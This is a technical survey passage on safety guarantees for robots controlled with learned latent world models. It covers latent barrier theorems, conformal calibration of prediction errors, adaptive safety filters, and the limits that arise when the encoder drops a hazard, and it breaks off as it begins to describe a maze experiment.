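The third condition is strict because Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe real state has the same encoding. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a robot with a clear path and a robot about to reverse into a box, that latent state counts as unsafe. A poor encoder may leave no safe latent states, and then the theorem doesn't apply. A safety classifier trained on examples can't establish this condition, because it would have to be right about every unsafe state.

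### What the two case studies used

| | Cart and pole | Two vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the pole upright | Keep a minimum distance |
| Real state | 4 numbers | 6 numbers |
| Latent state | 2 numbers, learned | 3 numbers, chosen by hand |
| Input to the encoder | Exact state | Exact state |
| Source of the error bound | Grid of test points | Assumed limit on disturbances |

In the vehicle study, one car has to avoid another that drives in a straight line at constant speed. The real state consists of both cars' positions and headings. The latent state keeps only the cars' relative position and the heading of the controlled car. Lutkus and colleagues wrote down the latent dynamics from the equations of motion and left out a disturbance of at most 1 unit of speed. This limit is also the model error η, so they didn't have to estimate anything from data.

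The required distance was 4.5. With L = 1 and β = 2, the margin is 0.5, so they built the barrier at a distance of 5. (Time is continuous in this study, which is why β can exceed 1.) They then simulated the worst disturbance, which always pushes the cars towards each other. The controlled car reached its goal and kept the required distance, although without the barrier it would have come too close. The simulation agrees with the theorem, which already guaranteed the required distance given the disturbance limit.

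The cart-and-pole study is closer to a learned world model. Lutkus and colleagues trained small neural networks to encode the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed as two numbers, and to predict how those numbers change. The study concerns stability rather than a safety barrier, so it uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step in the latent model. With model error, V may not reach zero, but it still falls to about Lη/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the proportion of V that remains after each step in the latent model.

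They estimated a slope L of 25.6, an error η of 0.0183 and a ρ of 0.85, which gives a level of V = 3.13. Measuring the effect of the error on V directly gave a level of 1.93, so the theorem's bound was about 60% too high. The largest region in which the theorem applied extended to V = 6.71. In simulation, the cart and pole settled from starting points in a much larger region, and came much closer to the target, than the theorem guarantees.

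Two details limit what this study proves. First, Lutkus and colleagues checked the conditions on a grid of points and approximated the regions from simulated drives, and they state that this doesn't rigorously verify stability. Second, the latent state has only two numbers while the real state has four, so some changes in the real state don't change the latent state, and V can be zero while the cart is still away from the target. The cart still returned to the target in the simulations, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

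Neither study used images, and Lutkus and colleagues name control from visual observations as future work. An engineer who knows the equations of motion and can justify a limit on disturbances could verify the error bound for the two cars. Someone with a simulator could check the bound on a fine grid over four numbers, and could make the check rigorous by also bounding how fast the error changes between grid points, but this approach fails for a camera image with 12,288 numbers.

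The operator of the camera robot could try to estimate η as the largest error observed in recorded drives. If the largest error among 10,000 independent transitions is 0.5 centimetres, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of new transitions from the same distribution have a larger error. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps still has about a 26% chance of at least one larger error if the steps are independent. The barrier theorem assumes that no such exceptions occur. Lutkus and colleagues suggest defining a probabilistic version of their error, which could then be estimated with conformal prediction.

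## What does calibration on real data guarantee?

Recorded drives can't establish the largest possible error, which the barrier theorem requires, but conformal calibration can use them to set a threshold that some errors may exceed.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal calibration. For the robot, it has three steps:

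1. Set aside n recorded transitions that the model never trained on.
2. Give each one a score that is higher when the prediction is worse, such as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next image.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. If that position is greater than n, set q to infinity.

If a new transition is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the joint ranking, so it is at or below q with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the score is poorly chosen, but a poor choice can make q too large to be useful.

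### Ten steps at 1% each

Suppose the operator wants at least a 90% chance that the error stays within the threshold at all ten steps of a plan. The chance that the error exceeds the threshold at least once is at most the sum of the chances at each step, even if the errors depend on each other. Allowing a 1% chance per step is therefore enough.

With α = 0.01 and 98 recorded transitions, the required position is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99. There is no 99th error, so the threshold is infinite. With 99 transitions, the position is exactly 99 and the threshold is the largest recorded error. A finite bound therefore needs at least 99 transitions. For an episode of 1,000 steps with the same 10% allowance, the minimum is 9,999.

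The 1% is again an average over calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 99 independent transitions, there is about a 5% chance (0.97⁹⁹) that more than 3% of new errors will exceed the threshold. More recordings reduce this variation.

The transitions also have to come from many drives, because errors within one drive tend to resemble each other. Scoring each drive by its largest error, as in the earlier example with 199 drives, avoids this problem. Nine drives are enough for a finite bound with a 10% allowance, provided the new drive is exchangeable with them.

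### A plan with room for errors

A limit on one-step errors doesn't directly limit where the robot will be ten steps later. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a method called SLS², which uses system level synthesis, a control technique that jointly chooses a path and a feedback controller to correct deviations from it.

Their world model is deterministic and compact. In the three tasks with safety constraints, the encoder compresses an image into 5 or 12 numbers, and the latent state also includes each number's change since the previous image. The method uses this model in three stages.

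**Error ellipsoids.** The prediction error e is the difference between the latent state inferred from the next image and the predicted one. Its score is

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where Σ describes how large errors usually are in each direction. Nath and colleagues fit Σ on half of the calibration data and use the other half to find the conformal threshold q. Suppose the camera robot's errors are typically 1 centimetre sideways and 3 centimetres forwards. With q = 4, the calibrated set of errors is an ellipse that extends 2 centimetres to each side and 6 centimetres forwards and backwards.

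**Tubes.** The planner then works out how far the robot could drift from the planned path if every error stays inside its ellipsoid. Near the path, it approximates the deviation Δs by

Δsₖ₊₁ = Aₖ Δsₖ + Bₖ Δuₖ + Eₖ wₖ, with ‖wₖ‖ ≤ 1

Here Δu is the correction to the planned action, A and B are the slopes of the learned dynamics, and Ew covers every error in the ellipsoid. The latent states that the robot could reach at each step form a tube around the path. If errors of up to 2 centimetres per step add up, the tube extends 20 centimetres to each side after ten steps. If the feedback controller halves the deviation at every step, the tube extends 2, 3 and 3.5 centimetres to each side after the first three steps and never more than 4.

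**Tightened constraints.** A safety classifier c gives higher scores to safer states. Nath and colleagues use held-out images of violations to set a threshold η, so that a new image of this kind scores below η with at least a chosen probability. At every step the plan must satisfy

c(planned state) ≥ η + τ

where τ is the most that the score could fall within the tube, according to the classifier's slope on the path. If the score falls by 1 for every centimetre closer to the box, η is 3 and the tube extends 4 centimetres, the planned state needs a score of at least 7. The tube must also lie in a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

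The robot carries out the first action, encodes the next image and plans again. Under Theorem 1 in the paper, the latent state and the actions stay inside their tubes for all T steps of a plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof allows an error probability of δ/T at each step, adds these probabilities as in the ten-step example, and concludes that the feedback controller can handle every case in which no error occurs.

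### Do the premises hold while the planner drives?

The theorem assumes that each error during planning is exchangeable with the calibration errors. But Nath and colleagues calibrate on recordings from expert controllers and other scripted policies, while their planner chooses its own actions. The limit on the tube keeps the planner near familiar states, but it doesn't exclude an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. The paper describes the calibration data as held out, but according to its appendix, the data came from the same rollouts used to train the models. If the model trained on the same transitions, the measured errors would be too small.

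Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much a change in behaviour can reduce coverage. Using a released DINO-WM model and 192 transitions recorded on a real Franka arm, they calibrated error thresholds mostly on small movements and tested them mostly on large ones, without changing the model or the arm. The model's errors were larger for large movements, so thresholds meant to cover 90% of errors covered only 55% under the strongest shift.

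They corrected this by giving more weight to calibration transitions that are more common under the new behaviour. If a movement is 20 times as common as before, its error counts 20 times. The weighted thresholds covered 91% when the researchers used the true weights and 90.9% when a classifier estimated them. Capping the weights at 5 reduced coverage to 83.8%. After weighting, 500 calibration transitions provided only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones.

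The experiment resampled existing transitions and didn't run a new policy on the arm. The shift was also easy to estimate because it depended on one known quantity, the size of the movement. For a planner, the weights would have to account for new states as well as new actions, and they can't correct for an action that never appears in the recordings. Weighting is even harder in SLS² because the calibrated threshold affects the plans, and the plans determine which weights are correct.

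The proof also treats the linear approximation of the dynamics as exact. The learned dynamics are nonlinear, and the calibrated ellipsoids don't cover the resulting error. Suppose the approximation omits a term equal to 0.05 times the square of the deviation, in centimetres. At a deviation of 4 centimetres, this term adds 0.8 centimetres to an allowance of 2. The planner also uses a linear approximation of the classifier, which is exact on the Cube task, where the classifier is linear, but can cause errors on the other two tasks.

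The planner calculates error ellipsoids for the states on the planned path, but the theorem also requires these to contain the ellipsoids for the states the robot actually reaches. This is not guaranteed on Reacher, where a neural network predicts a different Σ for each state and action, so a robot that drifts off the path may face larger errors than the plan allows for. The condition holds automatically on Cube and Rope, which use a single fixed Σ.

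Even with a calibrated classifier, a robot that stays inside the tube can still enter a violating state. Suppose η is chosen to guarantee that the classifier catches 90% of new violating images. If the robot stays in the tube and the constraint calculation is correct, every state it visits has a score of at least η, so any violation is one that the classifier missed. The 90% applies to images sampled the same way as the calibration images, but the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts, so the rate may not hold for the states it chooses. The theorem's 1 − δ doesn't account for the risk of missed violations.

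The error rates chosen for the experiments also weaken the guarantee. Nath and colleagues list 0.1 for Reacher and Cube and 0.4 for Rope. If these rates apply to a whole plan, the guaranteed probability of staying in the tube is 90% for Reacher and Cube and 60% for Rope. If they apply to each step, it is only 50% for Reacher's five-step plans, and there is no useful guarantee for the ten-step plans on the other two tasks.

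Even a 90% guarantee covers only one plan carried out to its end. SLS² makes a new plan after every action, and recorded episodes last up to about 100 steps. A longer guarantee would need a smaller allowed chance of failure per step and assurance that the planner can always find another safe plan. The planner also runs only one round of optimisation to save time, so the controller may not satisfy every constraint the theorem assumes it satisfies.

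### SLS² in simulation

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, an arm must carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms must move a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs without a violation.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
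|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| Constraints and familiar region, no tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| Constraints only, no tubes | 100% | 25.00% | 77.78% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

On Cube and Rope, the tubes improved safety by more than chance could easily explain. On Reacher, planning with constraints was already safe without them. SLS² still completed the task safely in 88.57% of Rope runs and at least 94% of runs on the other two tasks.

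The comparison with the latent safety filter is less informative. Nath and colleagues adapted the filter to their own model, and on Rope the adapted version was less safe than using no constraints. This type of filter reduced violations in its original experiments, so the result on Rope may reflect a poor adaptation.

With no violations in 35 independent runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. SLS² had two violations on Cube, so its rate there could be as high as about 17%. These counts measure violations, whereas the theorem concerns staying in the tube, which the paper illustrates with plotted rollouts.

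The robust planner hasn't shown the same results on a real robot. Two KUKA arms stretched and moved a real rope to match goal images, but they used the version of the planner without tubes or safety constraints. Speed would be another obstacle, because choosing one action in simulation took about 0.36 seconds on Cube and 0.65 seconds on Rope, while the recordings for both tasks had 20 steps per second.

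### A threshold that changes during the drive

Split conformal calibration fixes the threshold before the robot starts. If the floor is wetter than in the calibration recordings, the threshold stays too low for the whole drive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that adjusts the threshold after every observation.

The operator chooses a target miss rate α, where a miss is an error above the current threshold. The method keeps a working rate αₜ and sets the next threshold at the corresponding position among past errors. After each step it updates

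αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to raise the threshold. Each step without a miss raises the working rate by 0.01. If the first five steps are all misses, the working rate drops from 0.2 to 0. The threshold then becomes infinite, so the sixth step can't be a miss.

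This correction gives a bound on the miss rate over T steps:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT)

The bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if the errors are not exchangeable. For the settings above, the right-hand side is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it covers only the average over a stream of data. A robot with a miss rate of exactly 20% could predict accurately for 80 steps in the middle of the room and miss on all 20 steps beside the box. A rule that ignored the data could achieve the same rate by setting the threshold to infinity on four of every five steps and below every error on the fifth.

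### ACoFi adjusts the switching point

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that replaces the fixed threshold of a latent safety filter with an adaptive one.

After each action, the new image gives the filter another estimate of how safe that action was. It calculates this estimate, R, from the discounted safety Bellman equation, using the current margin l and the learned value of the new latent state. If Q was the predicted value, the score is max{Q − R, 0}, which counts only overestimates of safety. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a correction q. The next task action passes only if its predicted value is above

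q + γε + (1 − γ) l

where ε is the smallest acceptable value for the next state. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 3, the threshold is 0.158 when there have been no overestimates. If q rises to 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.658. An action with a predicted value of 0.4 would pass the first check and fail the second.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, task actions that lead to a learned value below ε make up at most a fraction α of all steps. They call this a soft safety guarantee. They also state that the same limit holds when only the steps on which the task policy acts are counted, but this doesn't follow. In one experiment with α = 0.2, the backup policy acted on an average of 424 of 1,000 steps. The limit over all steps would allow 200 task actions that lead to a value below ε. If all 200 occurred in the remaining 576 steps, they would make up about 35% of task actions.

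The learned value itself may also be wrong. If the critic gives a high value to a state just before a collision, that step doesn't count as a miss. Huriot and colleagues suggest that changes in the learned value should track real safety, but this is an additional assumption.

Their experiments use the same measure. In CarGoal, a simulated car had to reach goals using camera images. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

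| Controller | Steps below the limit on the learned value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi led to far fewer low-value steps than the fixed threshold, with similar use of the backup policy. But with either filter, the car reached about 80% fewer goals than without one. The number of low-value steps doesn't show how many real collisions ACoFi prevented, because a step can have a low learned value without a collision.

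In a simpler task, Huriot and colleagues randomly changed a car's speed and steering during the test. With both disturbances, ACoFi averaged 2.4 low-value steps per run, compared with 3.4 for the fixed threshold. Each version reached the goal in five of 16 runs. In both experiments, the critic learned from the simulator's true distances to obstacles, which provide better safety information than labelled images alone.

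### Comparing predictions with new images

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal adapt a latent safety filter using the world model's prediction error instead of the critic's. At every step, they measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers with the new image. They use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius based on past distances.

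Before the next action, the filter predicts the next latent state and searches for the lowest safety value within this radius of it. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of latent distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.2. With a radius of 2, it is −0.1, so the backup policy takes over. The radius can shrink again after a series of accurate predictions.

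A very large radius would include latent states that can't occur, so the researchers use complete recorded runs to set an upper limit, q_max. For each run, they find a distance that is exceeded by at most a fraction α_traj of the errors, and they apply conformal calibration to these distances to get q_max. In the simulated arm experiment, they used 100 runs, α_traj = 0.1 and a calibration failure probability of 0.05. With these settings, if a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 10% of its errors exceed q_max.

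Their theorem combines this limit with the adaptive one. With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and a drive of 100 steps, the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.85 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.47

with a probability of at least 95%. Up to 47 of the 100 steps may therefore fall outside. The published formula is looser than it needs to be, because its last term also covers miss rates below the target. An upper limit needs only (α + λ)/(λT), which is 0.05 here and reduces the total to 35%. For very long drives, both versions approach 30%.

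Exchangeability matters here even though the adaptive method doesn't need it. If a new floor causes errors above q_max at every step, the adaptive threshold can keep rising, but the radius can't. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that recovery actions can also break exchangeability if the calibration drives contain none. They write that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". The filter becomes more cautious only after a wrong prediction, so it may respond too late to an unexpected slip right beside the box. Its search for the lowest value also relies on the learned critic and may miss the worst state within the radius.

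### A slippery car, a vase and a tomato

The method's advantage is that a new image can reveal an error shared by all parts of the model. Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car's world model was trained on 1,500 drives without such an area.

In the example shown, UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, collided with the obstacle. Its networks' predictions continued to agree, so its uncertainty score stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi's score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered the area because the critic's safety estimate was rising. ACoFi compares two estimates from the same critic, which can be consistently wrong if it was trained on wrong predictions. The distance between predicted and inferred latent states rose sharply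 as soon as the car sped up, and the filter that uses this distance steered away in time.

In the second test, a simulated Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With no added disturbance, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods. The researchers then changed the time interval between the model's predictions or fed it old images. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often classified states as unfamiliar and left the arm stuck, so many of its runs ended in neither success nor failure. Its unfamiliarity score, which had been too low for the slippery car, was too high for much of this task. Which filter is preferable depends on how much worse a broken vase is than an unfinished run.

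On a real Franka arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a failure meant that the tomato landed outside. The researchers compared four filters in 480 replays of recorded actions. Each filter faced 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions:

- **Familiar throws:** all four filters prevented a significant number of failures.
- **Forceful throws:** the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
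- **Images delayed by ten steps:** the new filter still prevented many failures, and the best of the others prevented half as many.

The delay is two thirds of a second at the arm's 15 steps per second. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

These replays are better evidence about real failures than the theorem is. For the hardware, the researchers calibrated q_max on 30 drives with α_traj = 0.25 and a failure allowance of 0.25. Under the published formula, up to 62% of errors over 100 steps can fall outside the radius, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%. It may not apply to forceful throws or delayed images, which differ from the ordinary drives used for calibration. The replays are also limited because the recorded actions can't respond to the filter's corrections. A task policy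 that observes the arm might recover after an intervention or repeatedly push the arm back towards danger.

### Errors inside the bound can still cause a collision

The camera robot can collide with the box without breaking any of these guarantees, because each one limits something other than contact.

| Guarantee | Event with limited frequency or probability | A collision it allows |
|---|---|---|
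| SLS² | The latent state leaves the tube during one plan | The robot stays in the tube, but the classifier scores contact as safe |
| ACoFi | A task action leads to a low learned value | The critic gives a high value just before contact |
| *When World Models Lie* | A prediction error falls outside the radius | One of the permitted misses happens beside the box |

A robot with more misses can also have fewer collisions. One robot may have 47 misses while crossing an empty part of the room and never touch anything. Another may have a single miss in 100 steps, a miss rate of 1%, and commit a violation by hitting the box on that step.

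Setting the target miss rate to zero doesn't solve this. ACoFi's adaptive threshold then stays infinite, so the backup policy controls every step. The filter in *When World Models Lie* would keep its radius at q_max, which some errors may still exceed. To bound real violations with either method, the operator would also need evidence that the critic identifies danger correctly and that the backup policy can avoid it.

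## What if the latent state leaves out the hazard?

A latent safety filter can recognise a danger only if the latent state contains some trace of it. Suppose the camera robot is about to reverse, and the encoder produces the same latent state whether the floor behind the robot is clear or the box is there. A filter that reads only the latent state and the proposed action gets the same input in both cases, so it makes the same decision. It either lets the robot reverse into the box or stops it from reversing even when the floor is clear.

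Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state that no function of the latent state and the action can distinguish a safe case from a dangerous one if both inputs are the same. This limit therefore applies to safety classifiers, reachability values, latent barriers and monitors of model error. Better training of the filter doesn't help. Suppose 100 moments share the same latent state and action, and the action is dangerous in 10 of them because a box is behind the robot. An ideal classifier outputs a risk of 10% every time, so no threshold separates the 10 from the other 90. Random decisions don't help either, because a filter that accepts half of the safe cases will on average accept half of the dangerous ones.

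### Missing from the images or dropped by the encoder

Two situations can share a latent state because the camera doesn't show the difference, or because the images show it and the encoder drops it. A different encoder can recover a missing box only if the images show it. An RSSM can draw on the whole history of images, so if the robot saw the box two seconds ago and then turned away, the information is still available in principle.

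Encoders drop objects when leaving them out barely affects the training loss. A 6-by-6-pixel box covers 0.9% of a 64-by-64-pixel image, so an encoder trained to reconstruct images incurs little extra loss if the reconstruction shows plain floor instead of the box. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) calls this "object vanishing".

Training without reconstruction has a similar weakness. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the next latent state instead of the next image, and an extra loss keeps the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that the prediction loss and the extra loss can both reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small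 deviation grows unless a controller corrects it. Suppose the tilt of a pole on a cart doubles at every step, while a vibration in the cart halves at every step and doesn't depend on the tilt. If the encoder keeps only the vibration, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly while the pole falls over.

Their remedy adds a network that must reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latent states at its beginning and end. For linear systems, they prove that exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction in which the actions can move the state within that many steps. They also tested it on a simulated cart and pole, with images and sensor readings as input. A controller designed from a linear approximation of the latent model balanced the pole in none of ten trials without the extra network and in all ten with it. Planners that search through the full latent model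 succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with or without the network, so the original encoder had kept some information about the pole.

This remedy preserves information about what the robot's actions can change. If a box stays still whatever the robot does, an encoder may be able to drop the box's position and still reconstruct the robot's actions.

### A backup policy that avoids seeing the failure

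In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested latent safety filters on hazards that an ordinary camera shows poorly or too late. In their simulation, a vehicle may cross a hot plate but must not overheat. An infrared camera shows the vehicle's temperature at all times, but a colour camera doesn't show that the vehicle has burnt until it has left the plate.

The backup policy learned to accelerate off the plate when it had both cameras, but to stop on the plate when it had only the colour camera. Vehicles look burnt in the colour images only after they have left the plate, so staying put looks safe in the world model while the real vehicle overheats without any visible sign.

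The researchers then built a physical version in which a Franka arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate. The wax counts as overheated at an average of about 77 °C. The task policy holds the pan still, so only the filter can prevent a failure, by lifting the pan. Kim and colleagues trained three Dreamer-type world models on 180 recordings and tested each resulting filter 20 times. The last column gives the brightness of the wax in the infrared image when the filter intervened; a brightness of 0.75 counts as a failure.

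| World model | Lifted the pan | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared images | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour input, trained to reconstruct both | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, in which the model has to reconstruct infrared images during training but the robot needs only a colour camera afterwards. The backup policy learned to lift the pan, because the model could learn that lifting it cools the wax. But the filter didn't learn when to intervene. It acted earlier on average than the filter with an infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures.

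Poor timing is to be expected, since extra training targets add no information to the colour images. Kim and colleagues estimated how much an input reduces uncertainty about the safety label. The reduction was only about 15% for the colour-input model with infrared training, about the same as for the model trained on colour alone.

In the simulated task, colour images removed 18% of the uncertainty and infrared images 91%. Classifiers that used the same inputs differed much less in accuracy (86% and 98%), partly because most recorded moments were safe. An engineer who checked only accuracy might have approved the colour camera.

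### A full bottle and an empty one

In the wax task, the latent state doesn't show whether the robot is safe now. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure only once it has happened. A later version of the paper studies prediction gaps with an opaque bottle that may contain rice. A policy tilts the bottle, and the camera shows the rice only once it spills. A touch sensor gives the robot information about the contents before the tilt.

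Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration as a remedy. They recorded 50 spills and set each shield's threshold so that the shield should accept at most about 12% of the tilts that lead to a spill. They then ran each shield 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Sensors | Full bottle: tilt went ahead and spilled | Empty bottle: tilt went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
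| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both shields had a spill rate near the target, but the camera-only shield achieved this by blocking most tilts. It allowed 14% of dangerous tilts and 18% of harmless ones, which is close to ignoring the images and deciding at random. Calibration can therefore limit violations even when the latent state leaves out the hazard, but the robot gets little work done.

### How far safety can fall behind one latent state

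The barrier theorem by Lutkus and colleagues simply rules out any latent state that an unsafe real state shares. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, replace this yes-or-no test with a measurement. They call the set of true states that share a latent state z its fiber. Let h be the true safety margin, such as the clearance to the box, and choose one reference state x_z on the fiber. The fiber defect is

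D(z) = max over reachable x on the fiber of [ h(x_z) − h(x) ]

The defect measures how far the true margin can fall below the reference state's margin while the latent state stays the same. Suppose three real situations share a latent state and have clearances of 60, 45 and 25 centimetres. If the first is the reference, the defect is 60 − 25 = 35 centimetres.

If the latent barrier's value never exceeds the reference clearance, the true clearance is at least that value minus 35 centimetres. Adding the 5-centimetre margin for dynamics error from the earlier barrier example means the designer has to raise the barrier by 40 centimetres in total. The designer then has to check again that the robot can satisfy the barrier condition for the raised barrier.

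### Hidden information has to die out

Whether the defect stays finite depends on what happens to the discarded information over time. Mootz and colleagues analyse a system with two numbers, where the encoder keeps only one.

A quantity that the latent state leaves out stays within a limited range if it shrinks by itself. Suppose the robot tows a small cart that the camera doesn't show. The cart starts at most 2 centimetres to one side, bumps push it sideways by at most 1 centimetre per second, and the offset decays at a rate of 0.5 per second. The offset is then at most 2 + 1/0.5 = 4 centimetres to either side, so it differs by at most 8 centimetres between two states with the same latent state. At a decay rate of 0.1 per second, that limit rises to 24 centimetres.

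If the hidden number doesn't shrink but influences the one the encoder keeps, a program could work out the hidden number from how the latent state changes. But if the influence is weak, small measurement errors cause large errors in the reconstruction.

The remaining case is a hidden number that grows and never affects the latent state. Mootz and colleagues prove that if safety also keeps falling as that number grows, no function of the latent state can guarantee safety. The system then lacks what control theorists call detectability, which requires anything the measurements never reveal to die out by itself. For linear systems, under some further conditions, a latent barrier can guarantee safety exactly when no hidden growing direction affects safety. Every latent barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions then gives a guarantee with a finite margin.

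A cart-and-pole example shows how this failure can go completely unnoticed. The cart must stay on a track that extends 2 metres to each side of the middle, but the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed and drops the cart's position and speed. In one run, the cart starts at rest in the middle. In another, it starts 1.5 metres from the middle, moving outwards. The latent states, actions and model's prediction error are the same in both runs at every moment. The first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

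No monitor that reads only latent states and actions can distinguish these runs. That includes the monitor in *When World Models Lie*, which compares predicted and inferred latent states. It detected the slippery car only because the car's unexpected speed changed the inferred latent state.

A stationary box is a borderline case because its position neither grows nor decays over time. The linear theorem excludes such cases, so the designer has to calculate the defect directly. If one latent state represents both a robot 2 metres from the box and a robot touching it, the defect is 2 metres when the reference is the distant robot. This defect is finite, but few rooms have space for a 2-metre safety margin.

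### Sixty encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues then tested whether ordinary measurements would reveal a large defect. They trained 60 small encoders, each of which compresses the four numbers that describe a cart and pole into two. Thirty learned only to predict how the two numbers change and to imitate an expert controller. The other 30 also had a safety loss, which required a linear function of the two numbers to recover the cart's position. The true margin h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end.

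| | Plain encoders | Trained to predict safety |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the cart on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Controllers that acted only on the latent state kept the cart on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders, and the researchers excluded the one failure from further analysis. An engineer could not have identified which encoders support a guarantee from the controllers' performance or the model error. The safety-trained encoders had a slightly larger average model error, though that difference could be due to chance.

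The fiber defect separated the plain encoders from the safety-trained ones without any overlap. A defect of 0.80 corresponds to 1.6 metres of track, so nearly the same latent state could mean a cart near the middle or near the end. For the plain encoders, the average margin for model error was about 0.20. Together with the defect, this uses up the whole range of h, so the bound could not certify the cart as safe at any position. For the safety-trained encoders, the defect and the model-error margin add up to about 0.38, which leaves a stretch in the middle of the track where the bound could certify the cart as safe.

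The count of 29 out of 30 also depends on how fast the barrier lets the margin shrink. At the slowest of four settings, only 3 of the 30 safety-trained encoders had a usable bound, and at the fastest all 30 did. No plain encoder had one at any setting.

These encoders read the exact physical state instead of images, and Mootz and colleagues estimated all the margins from samples. They describe the results as a diagnosis at design time, because such estimates can be too low and don't certify any encoder. The analysis also assumes an encoder without memory, so it doesn't directly cover an RSSM.

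### Counting safe actions that share a cell with a hazard

Calculating a fiber defect requires the true state, which the operator of the camera robot doesn't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian developed a measure that requires only latent states, actions and labels for whether each action turned out to be safe, all of which recorded drives contain.

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so similar latent states and similar actions are grouped into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning an action that led to a violation. In this example, 100 safe actions and 10 hazards fall into four cells.

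| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 |

Cells B and D contain hazards and 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to stop every recorded hazard, and it then refuses exactly those 40 safe actions. If the operator tolerates missing two of the ten hazards, the filter can accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions.

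The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells. A filter that uses a trained classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, so the overlap doesn't limit what it can do.

### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used this measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. One block stands at a random place in each episode. The encoders receive two 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the ball's position and speed, so only the images reveal the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

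They compared three sources of latent states:

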